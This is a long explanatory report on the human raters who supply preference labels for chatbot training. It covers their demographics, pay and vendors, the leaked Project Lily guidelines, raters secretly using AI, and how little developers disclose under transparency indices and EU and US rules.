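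Asking the same question twice will not reveal whether groups understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. If women and men differ in this way, a comparison would show a stable gap that reflects how they read the instructions more than what they think of the answer. Researchers can check for this by interviewing raters or by testing whether particular items function differently across groups.

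Few preference datasets allow any of these checks, because raters rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating enough items to spot the least reliable raters would add 5% to 10% to the cost. A demographic comparison would be more convincing if it included such repeats and its result held with and without the least consistent raters.

### Small subgroups and privacy

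PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment added four languages but covered only five countries, and its raters also had to know English. Both relied on people who look for paid tasks online, and OpenAssistant relied on enthusiasts. None of the three datasets reached people who rarely use the internet, though chatbots may affect those people too.

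Even a large dataset can have few people in some groups once researchers divide it up. Community Alignment's balanced American sample has 350 raters, of whom about 48 are Hispanic, 34 are Black and 19 call themselves very right-leaning. If those 19 split about evenly on a question, the margin of error would be more than 20 points either way. Few researchers would try to compare even narrower groups, such as conservative Black women and conservative white women.

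More detailed profiles would help, but they make people easier to identify. A PRISM profile can combine someone's age, religion, birthplace and job status with what they wrote about abortion or their family. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for personal information and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but acknowledge that a risk remains. Community Alignment's instructions told raters to leave out personal details.

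### Have any chatbots learned from this data?

NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 to train the reward model for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chatbot released in 2024. The HelpSteer raters are therefore known to have influenced a model that people can download, though NVIDIA's data include little information about them as individuals. Open-source developers have also trained models on OpenAssistant's conversations.

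No developer is publicly known to have trained a commercial chatbot on PRISM, DICES or Community Alignment, though a company could have done so without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment as a research resource and don't report using it in any Meta product.

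## Who does paid rating work in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it looked for people with good English and tact. By 2025, vendors recruiting raters for commercial chatbots were advertising for dermatologists, lawyers and poets. Generalists still did much of the work, usually for much less money than specialists.

### Why developers wanted experts

As chatbots improved, ordinary raters found it harder to tell which answer was better. Meta's raters had already struggled with this in the later batches for Llama 2, and Chatbot Arena's voters often missed factual errors. A layperson comparing two well-written answers about a rash can pick the friendlier one, while a dermatologist might notice that it recommends a cream that would make the rash worse.

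Developers also had less reason to pay people for easy comparisons, since a model could make each one for under a cent by Lambert's estimate. They were training models more on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, and needed specialists to write the problems and define a correct solution.

A weak job market helped supply the experts. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, US unemployment reached a four-year high in November 2025, and white-collar workers who had applied for hundreds of jobs were turning to rating work. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist, lost his job of more than 20 years in 2024.

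Dzieza, who investigated Remotasks in 2023, returned to the subject in *You Could Be Next*, for The Verge and New York Magazine. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes its opening, about a woman called Katya who had moved from journalism to content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. She then saw a LinkedIn post from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour.

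Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes a passage about Katya, who joined a project and was not told whose AI she was training. Hundreds of people on the project were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made each answer ideal.

A checklist can have more influence than a preference label, which covers only one pair of answers, because a developer can have a model mark thousands of answers against the same checklist. If the writer of a checklist for the would-be baker's question includes "acknowledges what the parents have given up", answers like A will lose marks every time. Expertise helps much less here than with the rash, because a doctorate doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much say parents should have.

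### Scale, Surge and Mercor

Scale AI had supplied raters to OpenAI since 2019. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. A vendor sees a developer's guidelines and often the answers of unreleased models, so Meta's rivals had an obvious reason to avoid one that Meta partly owned.

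Surge AI, which had recruited most of WebGPT's raters and grown without outside investors, already had more revenue than Scale. Reuters put 2024 revenue at over $1 billion for Surge and about $870 million for Scale. Surge's raters may not know they work for it. In 2023 Dzieza found that DataAnnotation and two similar websites appeared to belong to Surge, whose chief executive would neither confirm nor deny it.

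Mercor grew fastest. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* reports that three young friends founded it in 2023 as a marketplace to match software engineers in India with American companies. By December 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, although it had only about 200 staff in the United States. Mint reports that it hired more than 30,000 contractors that year and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

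Applicants to Mercor first have a video interview with an AI. Mint describes the interview of Katie Williams, a 30-year-old in Houston who had trained as a video editor. She then captioned video clips and rated generated videos for up to $45 an hour. Mercor pays $250 to people who refer a successful applicant. Referrals may fill a pool with people from the same professions and social circles, but Mercor has not published how many of its raters were referred.

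In April 2026 Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach at the vendor, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. OpenAI's raters were still working through Mercor in September.

A developer that changes vendors may get quite different raters. Touvron and colleagues found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect Llama 2's performance. No developer that left Scale has published a comparison of its labels from before and after the change. Vendors' pools of raters may also overlap, because many raters work through several vendors, and the same person could rate answers for rival companies.

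Elon Musk's xAI employed many of its raters directly, and in September 2025 it laid off about 500 of them, roughly a third of its data annotation team according to Business Insider. It told staff it was scaling back its generalist tutors and said publicly that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Tutors had just taken tests to sort them into roles, covering coding, medicine and Grok's personality. The layoffs also changed who would apply xAI's instructions on political answers, if those were still in force.

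### A survey of American workers

Journalists' interviews can't show how typical their subjects are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a better indication, with a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity ran the survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each.

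TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Participation was voluntary, and respondents did not have to identify themselves. People with complaints were probably more likely to see the survey and answer it. A doctor earning $200 an hour from occasional Mercor tasks probably had less reason to respond.

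The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their job titles included AI trainer and LLM evaluator, but also search quality rater and content writer, so some had probably never judged a chatbot's answer.

Of those who gave their gender, 52% were women and 39% men. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80% were white, 10% Hispanic, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander, 8% Black and 3% Native American. These figures add up to 110%, so some people chose more than one. The mix looks much like that of Anthropic's general crowd workers in 2022.

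About a third of respondents (34%) reported a disability, compared with roughly one in ten in Anthropic's surveys. The questions may have differed, but several interviewees said they chose the work because they could do it at home. One had left an on-campus job after catching COVID three times. People whose health or caring duties keep them at home may therefore be over-represented among American raters, which could matter when they judge answers about illness or benefits.

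The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and fewer than half lived on income from their data job alone. The table compares these figures with pay reported elsewhere.

| Workers | Hourly pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Telus raters | $12–$14 | One search rater's account |
| Survey respondents, part-time employees | $14.60 | Median |
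| Survey respondents, full-time employees | $21.00 | Median |
| Survey respondents, independent contractors | $20.50 | Median |
| Copywriters recruited by Crossing Hurdles | From $45 | Advertised minimum |
| Poets at Mercor | Up to $150 | Maximum |
| Dermatologists at Mercor | Up to $250 | Maximum |

Independent contractors in the survey have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime, and more than half of them received no pay for training. Unpaid waiting also lowers real earnings, since two thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks and only 30% received pay for that time. The Alphabet Workers Union press release *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) concludes that the poor conditions found in the global South are also widespread in the United States. Respondents' pay is still several times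 what Kenyan workers on Remotasks earned in early 2023, although American living costs are much higher.

Some of these conditions could affect the labels directly. Employers set a target time per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of those respondents thought it was often too short for accurate work. A former worker for Outlier, one of Scale's websites, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater with so little time may have to judge an answer by its opening and formatting. Many respondents also escalated or skipped tasks because they lacked time, so the longest and hardest items may have gone to the raters most willing to rush.

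Only 13% of respondents said they never received tasks for which they lacked training, while 46% received them at least several times a week.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Many of the people who rate Google's AI work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of them itself and brings in others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater may therefore be paid by Digitive, one of those firms, take instructions from GlobalLogic and judge answers for Google.

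One GlobalLogic rater had learned to judge a language model's answers for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance, and enjoyed it. Then, without warning, her tasks began changing every day. Another, in Texas, said raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using written instructions that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. On matters of taste, "accuracy" can only mean matching somebody else's choice, so raters would have to work out what the reviewer wanted.

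GlobalLogic's raters also worked under time pressure. A Digitive worker had five minutes for each fact-checking task and described herself as "a factory worker for knowledge". Another recalled the head of the Google rating projects warning that people would lose their jobs if they didn't get faster, because GlobalLogic had not yet won the contract.

While job advertisements asked for more expertise, Google began to require less of it. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, raters of Google's Gemini chatbot could previously skip specialized answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood instead. Under the new rule, a rater who doesn't know whether a drug dose is right might reward the answer for its clear layout.

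Vendors don't always use the expertise they recruit for. One worker with a PhD said that recruiters had wanted people with knowledge of specific areas of biology, but that people with and without advanced degrees did the same work on all but one task. A former Outlier worker with a business background had an answer marked down by someone without one. The number of raters with doctorates therefore wouldn't show how many labels came from people judging their own subject.

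### Project Lily

In September 2026, leaked documents gave the first detailed view of how OpenAI's raters work since the InstructGPT paper. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of raters reading real prompts from ChatGPT users, sometimes whole conversations. Each rater sums up what the user seems to want, then scores and criticizes several ChatGPT answers.

Punto Informatico, an Italian news site, adds that the rater compares four answers and must note at least three things that fit or don't fit the behavior OpenAI expects. Each answer gets a score from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). InstructGPT's raters also used a seven-point scale. The reports don't describe how OpenAI uses the new scores in training.

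The guidelines cover style in much more detail than InstructGPT's published excerpt. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists overuse of emojis, "AI-speak", patronizing tones and flattery among the faults raters look for. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not claim experiences, as in "as a chef, I like to...". Raters flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts, so OpenAI presumably has other people or models do that.

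Raters on Project Lily probably have less room for their own taste than raters on InstructGPT did. If the would-be baker asked ChatGPT about her plan, a rater who loved an enthusiastic answer would have to mark it down for flattery. This gives OpenAI a check on the kind of approval that users had rewarded with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update. But one rater told Cox that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another, which would leave raters to rely on their own judgment.

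Raters on Project Lily also know more about the person asking than InstructGPT's raters, who had to guess. Above some prompts, Project Lily's raters see a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, sometimes including where the user may live. A rater could learn from it that the would-be baker lives with her parents or comes from a country where families usually decide such things together. The summaries reduce users' privacy. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal details, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

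The rater who spoke to Cox about pay was in North America and earned more than $50 an hour. Crossing Hurdles, the recruiter whose post Katya answered, finds people for the project, and Mercor pays them.

Other companies have people read real conversations too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does, and Google says on its privacy pages that people may review some saved Gemini chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors working on projects to personalize its AI may see certain personal information.

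Microsoft's instructions to its raters were almost the opposite of OpenAI's. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on contractors' accounts and internal documents, that at least hundreds of people judge images edited by Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The instructions told raters comparing two edited images to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, to "go with your first impression", which might well differ between raters.

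Many of the Copilot requests were sexual, such as shortening a real woman's skirt. Raters had to decide which image carried out the request better, and some found this disturbing. One complained of having to consider which model had produced "the appropriate bust size". A rater who thinks neither image should exist has no obvious way to record that in a comparison.

### Raters who use AI

Some of these raters have been using chatbots to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three people working on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that others had lost their jobs for it. One said it happened "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to doing it and shared what looked like a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work.

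Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so. A Mercor spokeswoman had already told Mint that some raters were using AI to critique AI. The company makes its raters install time-tracking software partly to prevent this.

OpenAI's projects also employ people to check other raters' work. According to one document, AI-detection software is unreliable and the checkers must not use it. Instead, they look for repeated words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would make cheating easier to hide.

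Most of these clues appear in writing, not in scores, so a rater who lets ChatGPT choose the scores but writes the criticisms herself will be hard to catch unless she works too fast. Removals show that the practice exists, but their number probably understates how common it is.

Nobody has published a measured rate for a commercial rater pool. The nearest figures come from online workers who had to write text:

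- Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's writing, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.
- In a second experiment that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a rate of about 30% when workers had no instructions on the matter. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

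These figures may be too high for raters, because choosing between two short answers is easier than writing a summary, which gives them less reason to cheat, and a Mercor rater on $50 an hour has more to lose than someone earning a dollar for a task. They could also be too low, because Project Lily asks for written criticism too, chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, and the higher pay gives raters a strong reason to keep up with the targets. The second experiment suggests that a ban alone doesn't end the practice.

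Even if only a moderate share of raters let a chatbot choose, that could change what a reward model learns. Suppose seven in ten people prefer answer A in the earlier example of the would-be baker, and 30% of raters let a chatbot choose. If the chatbot always picks B, A's share of the labels falls from 70% to 49%, and the reward model ends up slightly favoring B, which most people like less. If the chatbot always picks A, the share rises to 79%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.3 instead of 0.85, which overstates the preference for A.

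Hidden AI use also undermines demographic tables. If many raters in a pool spanning 50 countries paste the answers into ChatGPT, their labels will partly reflect one model's preferences. Developers who deliberately use AI labels at least know which ones they are. When an OpenAI rater secretly uses ChatGPT, OpenAI pays human rates for ChatGPT's ratings of its own answers. It is still fair to call such data "human feedback" in the sense that a person submitted every label, but nobody outside the company can tell what share of the labels a person decided.

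Some raters cheat without AI. A fourth person, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the rater as unsure whether this mattered, since hundreds of others rated the same prompts. If that many did, one saboteur would have little effect, but a prolific one could do real damage on a task with a single rater per prompt.

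### Nationality, politics and label shares

Nobody has published the nationalities of the raters on OpenAI's, Google's or Microsoft's current projects. One Project Lily rater worked in North America, and all the respondents to the union-backed survey worked in the United States, but this is not evidence about the offshore workforces that also serve these companies. The reviewer rules in the OpenAI documents ban AI translation as well as Grammarly, which is a small hint that some reviewers are not confident writers of English.

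No one has published data on these raters' politics either. The move to experts may have shifted the raters to the left, because Americans with postgraduate degrees lean towards the Democrats. Community Alignment's American raters, most of them graduates, also leaned left. But specialists paid to check medical advice or computer code rarely judge political answers, so any shift may have had little effect on the models.

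The size of the pools is better documented than how the work is divided within them. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, about 250 times as many as worked on InstructGPT. If 100 of 10,000 raters supplied half the labels and the rest supplied the other half, with each half split evenly, the effective number of raters would be about 400, though the reported headcount would still be 10,000.

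## Why developers withhold rater composition, and how they are scored for it

Cox's leaked documents were news partly because OpenAI had told the public so little about its raters since its InstructGPT survey in 2022. Other developers also now say little about theirs, and some never published much.

### Ten questions about six model families

For his 2025 audit, Chalkidis read the papers, technical reports and model cards for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen, looking for answers to the same ten questions about each family. Three concern the developer's objectives: which ones it trained for, who chose them, and which takes priority when two conflict. Six concern the labels: how raters record their judgments, where the prompts come from, whether the developer discards any labels, how many it has, how it trains on them, and whether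 it publishes them. The last question covers the raters' vendors, screening, training and headcount, and whether the developer looked for particular demographics.

He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for an account complete enough for open science. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama models scored well, and later models in those families came with far less information or none. He gave all the grades himself, so another reader might have graded some answers slightly differently, but the passages he quotes make the pattern clear.

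| Model family | Fullest account of the raters | What later documents add |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT: vendors, screening, guidelines, survey | GPT-4: a brief description of the same ranking process, and a statement that OpenAI collected more comparisons |
| Claude | Anthropic's 2022 paper: recruitment sites, pay arrangements, survey | Claude 2: some feedback in languages other than English. Claude 3 and 4: several data platforms manage the workers |
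| Gemini | Gemini 1: Google considered diversity in some projects | Gemini 1.5: a brief mention of comparisons |
| Gemma | None | None, beyond a statement that human raters supplied preferences |
| Llama | Llama 2: selection tests | Llama 4: vendors supplied human-generated data |
| Qwen | None | Qwen 2.5: the qualities raters should look for |

In its statement for Claude 3, Anthropic says that the platforms' workers choose between outputs, score them on a range of criteria and try to make the model misbehave. This confirms that people were still supplying preference labels, but the statement doesn't name the platforms or give the workers' countries or number. The documentation for Claude 4 has a similar statement. Anthropic also disclosed that it had added non-English feedback for Claude 2, but not the languages or the amount, so outsiders can't tell how many people supplied it or how many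 countries they were in.

Google's wording for Gemini is vaguer. The company considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but Chalkidis could not tell whether these included collecting preference labels. Google also applies its own best practices to data collection, based on guidance about buying data work responsibly from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. Following that guidance would not reveal who the workers were. For Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, Chalkidis found no answer to six of his ten questions. He suggests that the Gemini report may serve as the foundation for both families.

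In 2022 Google published some demographic information about LaMDA's raters, and DeepMind did the same for Sparrow's. Because the audit starts with Gemini, Google appears never to have described its raters, when in fact its disclosure also declined, but earlier.

Alibaba has disclosed more about what raters should look for than about who they are. The Qwen 2.5 report lists truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing", with a short description of each. Raters may well disagree about whether an answer is biased, possibly depending on where they grew up. Chalkidis found no information about how Alibaba hired or trained its raters, or how many labels they produced.

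Even early rater pools are easy to misdescribe. Besides mistaking InstructGPT's ethnicity figure for a location, Chalkidis describes the early pools as 30 to 40 people, the vast majority under 35. This roughly fits OpenAI's respondents, but Anthropic used hundreds of crowd workers, and most of those who answered its survey were 35 or older.

Part of the decline comes from a change in the kind of documents developers publish. The early accounts were research papers about how to train a model on human feedback, so they described the feedback. Later technical reports and system cards mostly cover test results and new abilities. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers took up the matter. A company that publishes less about its training will also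 publish less about its raters, even if it has nothing to hide about them.

### How the Transparency Index works

Chalkidis's grades cover a single subject, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about subjects from electricity use to complaints procedures. A company earns one point for each of the index's 100 indicators that it satisfies. The points are for disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that disclosed paying raters $2 an hour could earn the same point as one that disclosed paying $50.

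The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had seven indicators on "data labor". They covered whether the developer used human labor, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, how the law or their employer protected them, what instructions they received, and which outside companies took part. The researchers included these indicators out of concern about exploitation, which is why they cover wages and not education, first language or politics. Only location bears directly on a pool's composition, and none of the seven covers how the labels are spread among the raters.

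That edition scored ten companies on information the researchers found themselves. The average was 37 out of 100, and all ten were opaque about data labor.

The second edition came out about seven months later and used the same 100 indicators, but companies now submitted their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information. The average score rose to 58 across 14 developers. Human labor was one of the three areas where companies added the most information, but several did so by stating that they used none. Those statements are real disclosures, but a reader of the scores could mistake them for progress in describing raters. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) listed data labor among the subjects on which most or all developers remained opaque.

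In December 2025 the average fell to about 41, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The fall says little about raters, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged. Many had become stricter, and the 13 companies included several that the Index had never scored. The seven data-labor indicators gave way to three:

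- **New human-generated data sources:** the five largest sources of data that people produced for the model.
- **Instructions for data generation:** what the developer told those people to do.
- **Data laborer practices:** how the developer compensated them, where they were and what labor protections they had.

Wan and colleagues also compared the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Seven scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35. But the questions changed between the two years, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the companies stopped disclosing. Individual disclosures are better evidence. Wan and colleagues list Meta's instructions for creating data among the things it disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025, which matches what Chalkidis found when he compared the Llama 2 and Llama 4 documents.

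### Which companies described their human data?

The three indicators belong to a group of 12 called Data Acquisition, which also covers web crawling, licensed text, user data and synthetic data. Wan and colleagues' paper gives each company one score for the whole group, but that score still narrows down how many of the three the company could have satisfied. The other nine indicators are worth nine points in total, so a company with 11 points must have satisfied at least two of the three. The table converts the published percentages into points.

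| Company | Data Acquisition points, out of 12 | Possible points on the three human-data indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each | 0 to 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI therefore missed at least two of the three. xAI missed all three, although it employed many of its raters directly and would have known where they lived and how much they were paid. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells mainly to businesses, probably earned all three. Wan and colleagues note that only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data, which would account for the one point AI21 lacked.

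Even a developer with a full score may have disclosed little about its raters. The indicators cover human-generated data generally, which can include written answers as well as preference labels. A company also earns a point if it says it lacks the information and names the party that has it, and generally if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. A developer could therefore satisfy the indicator on workers' pay and location by naming its vendor, without disclosing any wages or countries. The rule is fair to developers that don't know, and for most chatbots the vendor's name would itself be new information.

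The scoring is fairly consistent. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points on average after they supplied corrections and new material.

A low score can also reflect lack of effort. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's, from public documents. The company-written reports scored about twice as high, partly because only a company can release information it hasn't already published. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers approached don't appear in the Index. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part. Microsoft uses contractors to judge edited images for Copilot. One company told the researchers its team was too busy.

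### Reasons developers give

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld details of how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety.

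Google was more specific, claiming among other things that details about its training data and how it acquired that data could help someone poison it, meaning plant misleading material in it. This could apply to raters, since someone who knew which vendor Google used and how it screened applicants could get hired and choose bad answers on purpose. But vendors advertise these jobs openly, so a saboteur doesn't need Google's help to find one. Knowing that 30% of the raters live in India, or that most have degrees, would help even less.

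None of these companies was talking about raters in particular. Anthropic's sentence covers 27 subjects, so it doesn't show that Anthropic considered publishing its raters' nationalities and decided that a rival would benefit.

### Reasons outsiders infer

Competition is a plausible reason for keeping some of the information private. A rival would learn a lot from the labels and something from the guidelines or the name of a good vendor, but it's much harder to see what it could do with a table of raters' ages and countries. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tables in 2022, when they were already competing. IBM's perfect score shows that a company can disclose this kind of information and stay in business. However, a developer that buys few human labels gives up little by describing them, and IBM sells mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers take on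 some of the risk of the models they build on and so have more reason to ask how they were made.

Vendors add to the secrecy through their contracts and code names. They usually keep the raters' records, so a developer may not know where its raters live. The developer could still find out, since it helps write the contract, and Meta obtained this information from a vendor for Community Alignment.

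Chalkidis suspects that companies also benefit from hiding how much their products depend on low-paid people, a practice that other scholars call labor obfuscation. The early papers describe small groups of educated contractors. Reports of outsourcing to poorer countries began to appear in 2023, including Perrigo's article on Sama, which would have given companies a reason to stay quiet about pay and location. But the timing is weak evidence of this motive, since developers also stopped publishing facts that would embarrass nobody, such as how many labels they had collected or how they chose the prompts. Developers would be unlikely to cite their reputation as a reason, and none has done so.

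Privacy is a better reason to withhold rater composition when the pool is small. OpenAI thanked 39 InstructGPT raters by name and published a table that included one Zimbabwean and one Albanian. Someone who knew a little about the named raters might well have identified those two, and then guessed at their education or age. In a pool of 10,000, a developer could merge any category with fewer than, say, 20 people and publish the rest safely.

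OpenAI cited legal limits on hiring by demographic criteria, but those limits didn't stop it from surveying the raters it had already hired, or Meta from asking Community Alignment's raters about their politics. A company might prefer not to hold such sensitive information, but an anonymous survey avoids most of that problem.

Chalkidis gives more weight to three more ordinary explanations. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning and to models that handle images or use tools. They may feel that collecting preferences is no longer new enough to write about. They also increasingly train on labels and text that models produce, so human feedback is a smaller share of the data. Meta acknowledged as early as Llama 3 that models had generated most of its training data.

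The shrinking share of human labels is a better explanation for developers saying less about their raters than for saying nothing. The documentation for Claude 4 still mentions data workers, and OpenAI was running projects with more than 10,000 contractors in 2026. A smaller share of a much larger dataset can also contain more human labels than before. If people now judge mainly the cases that models find difficult, as some researchers recommend, it matters more who those people are.

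Developers most likely withhold rater composition because they have modest reasons to do so and almost no reason to disclose it. Wan and colleagues found that some companies disclosed nearly everything about how they built their models while others disclosed nothing, and concluded that companies largely chose how much to disclose. The three companies that scored highest for disclosure all sell mainly to businesses. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users can't easily demand a description of its raters, and few would switch to another chatbot because they didn't get one.

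### What outsiders cannot check

If a chatbot is updated and starts urging the would-be baker to stay in medical school, an outsider can show that the advice changed but not why. The developer may have rewritten its guidelines, changed vendors, replaced some raters with a model, or changed the pretraining text.

Claims about diversity are also impossible to verify. Google's statement that it considered ethnicity when recruiting Gemini's raters would be accurate whether the pool was balanced or 90% white. No one can tell whether a diverse pool produced diverse labels without knowing how many labels each person supplied.

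Another gap concerns overlap between companies. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people to choose between them. They then gave each dilemma to 25 language models 20 times, telling them to commit to a single recommendation. When people were evenly split, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% agreed on average, however divided the people were.

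Reinforcement learning could explain why a single model is consistent, but the agreement between rival companies' models is harder to account for. The companies may have trained on much of the same text, written similar guidelines or used labels from the same models. They may also have used many of the same raters, who often work through several vendors. If every company's pool leaned 55 to 45 in the same direction, training could push every chatbot to the same side. Testing this would require knowing how each company's raters split on such questions and how many of them also rate for its rivals, and no developer publishes either.

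Disclosure would also let people compare the developer's account with the raters' own. Journalists found the Kenyan, Filipino and American raters through individual interviews, and a reader can't tell whether these workers supplied 1% of a model's labels or half. A developer that considers such reports unrepresentative could resolve the question by publishing a table of each rater group's share of the labels.

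### What a fuller disclosure would contain

The Index and Chalkidis's questionnaire together amount to a proposed standard. The Index covers pay, location, labor protections and instructions, and the questionnaire adds the hiring route, screening, headcount and demographics, but neither covers label concentration.

A developer could fill these gaps on one page. It could report the number of raters, the effective number, and the share of labels, rather than of people, from each country, first language and level of education. It could ask about politics and religion in a voluntary survey and publish the response rate. It could also report how often raters agreed with its staff in screening, since a strict agreement test can cancel out much of the diversity in a pool. None of this would require releasing labels or identifying raters.

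A developer could still meet such a standard with inaccurate data. Some raters lie about where they live, and some let a chatbot make their choices, so the developer would be publishing what its vendors believe about the raters. But it could have an auditor check a sample of accounts, which outsiders can't do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of the data they trained on. The Act's rules for these developers took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect the summary to make companies more open about training data, and they matched their 2025 indicators to the EU's template for it. But a company could report in its summary that it used human preference comparisons and leave out the raters' countries, numbers and pay.

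The Act also requires technical documentation for regulators, including where training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it. The documentation could cover the vendors that supplied preference labels, but the public has no right to see it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the Index, was one of the code's 13 authors. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, while Meta and Alibaba had signed none of it. Mistral, the only EU company in the Index, scored zero on Data Acquisition despite signing, though the researchers believe the code came too late to affect the 2025 scores.

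California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets. For a dataset with labels, the description must include the types of labels. A developer could comply by stating that its data include human preferences between pairs of answers, without saying who expressed them.

In the United States, raters' politics would seem to matter most in federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order allows a company to show this by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, but it doesn't mention raters. A company could therefore sell the government a model whose raters all belonged to one party, or were told to mark down one side's arguments, as long as the documents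 it disclosed looked neutral.
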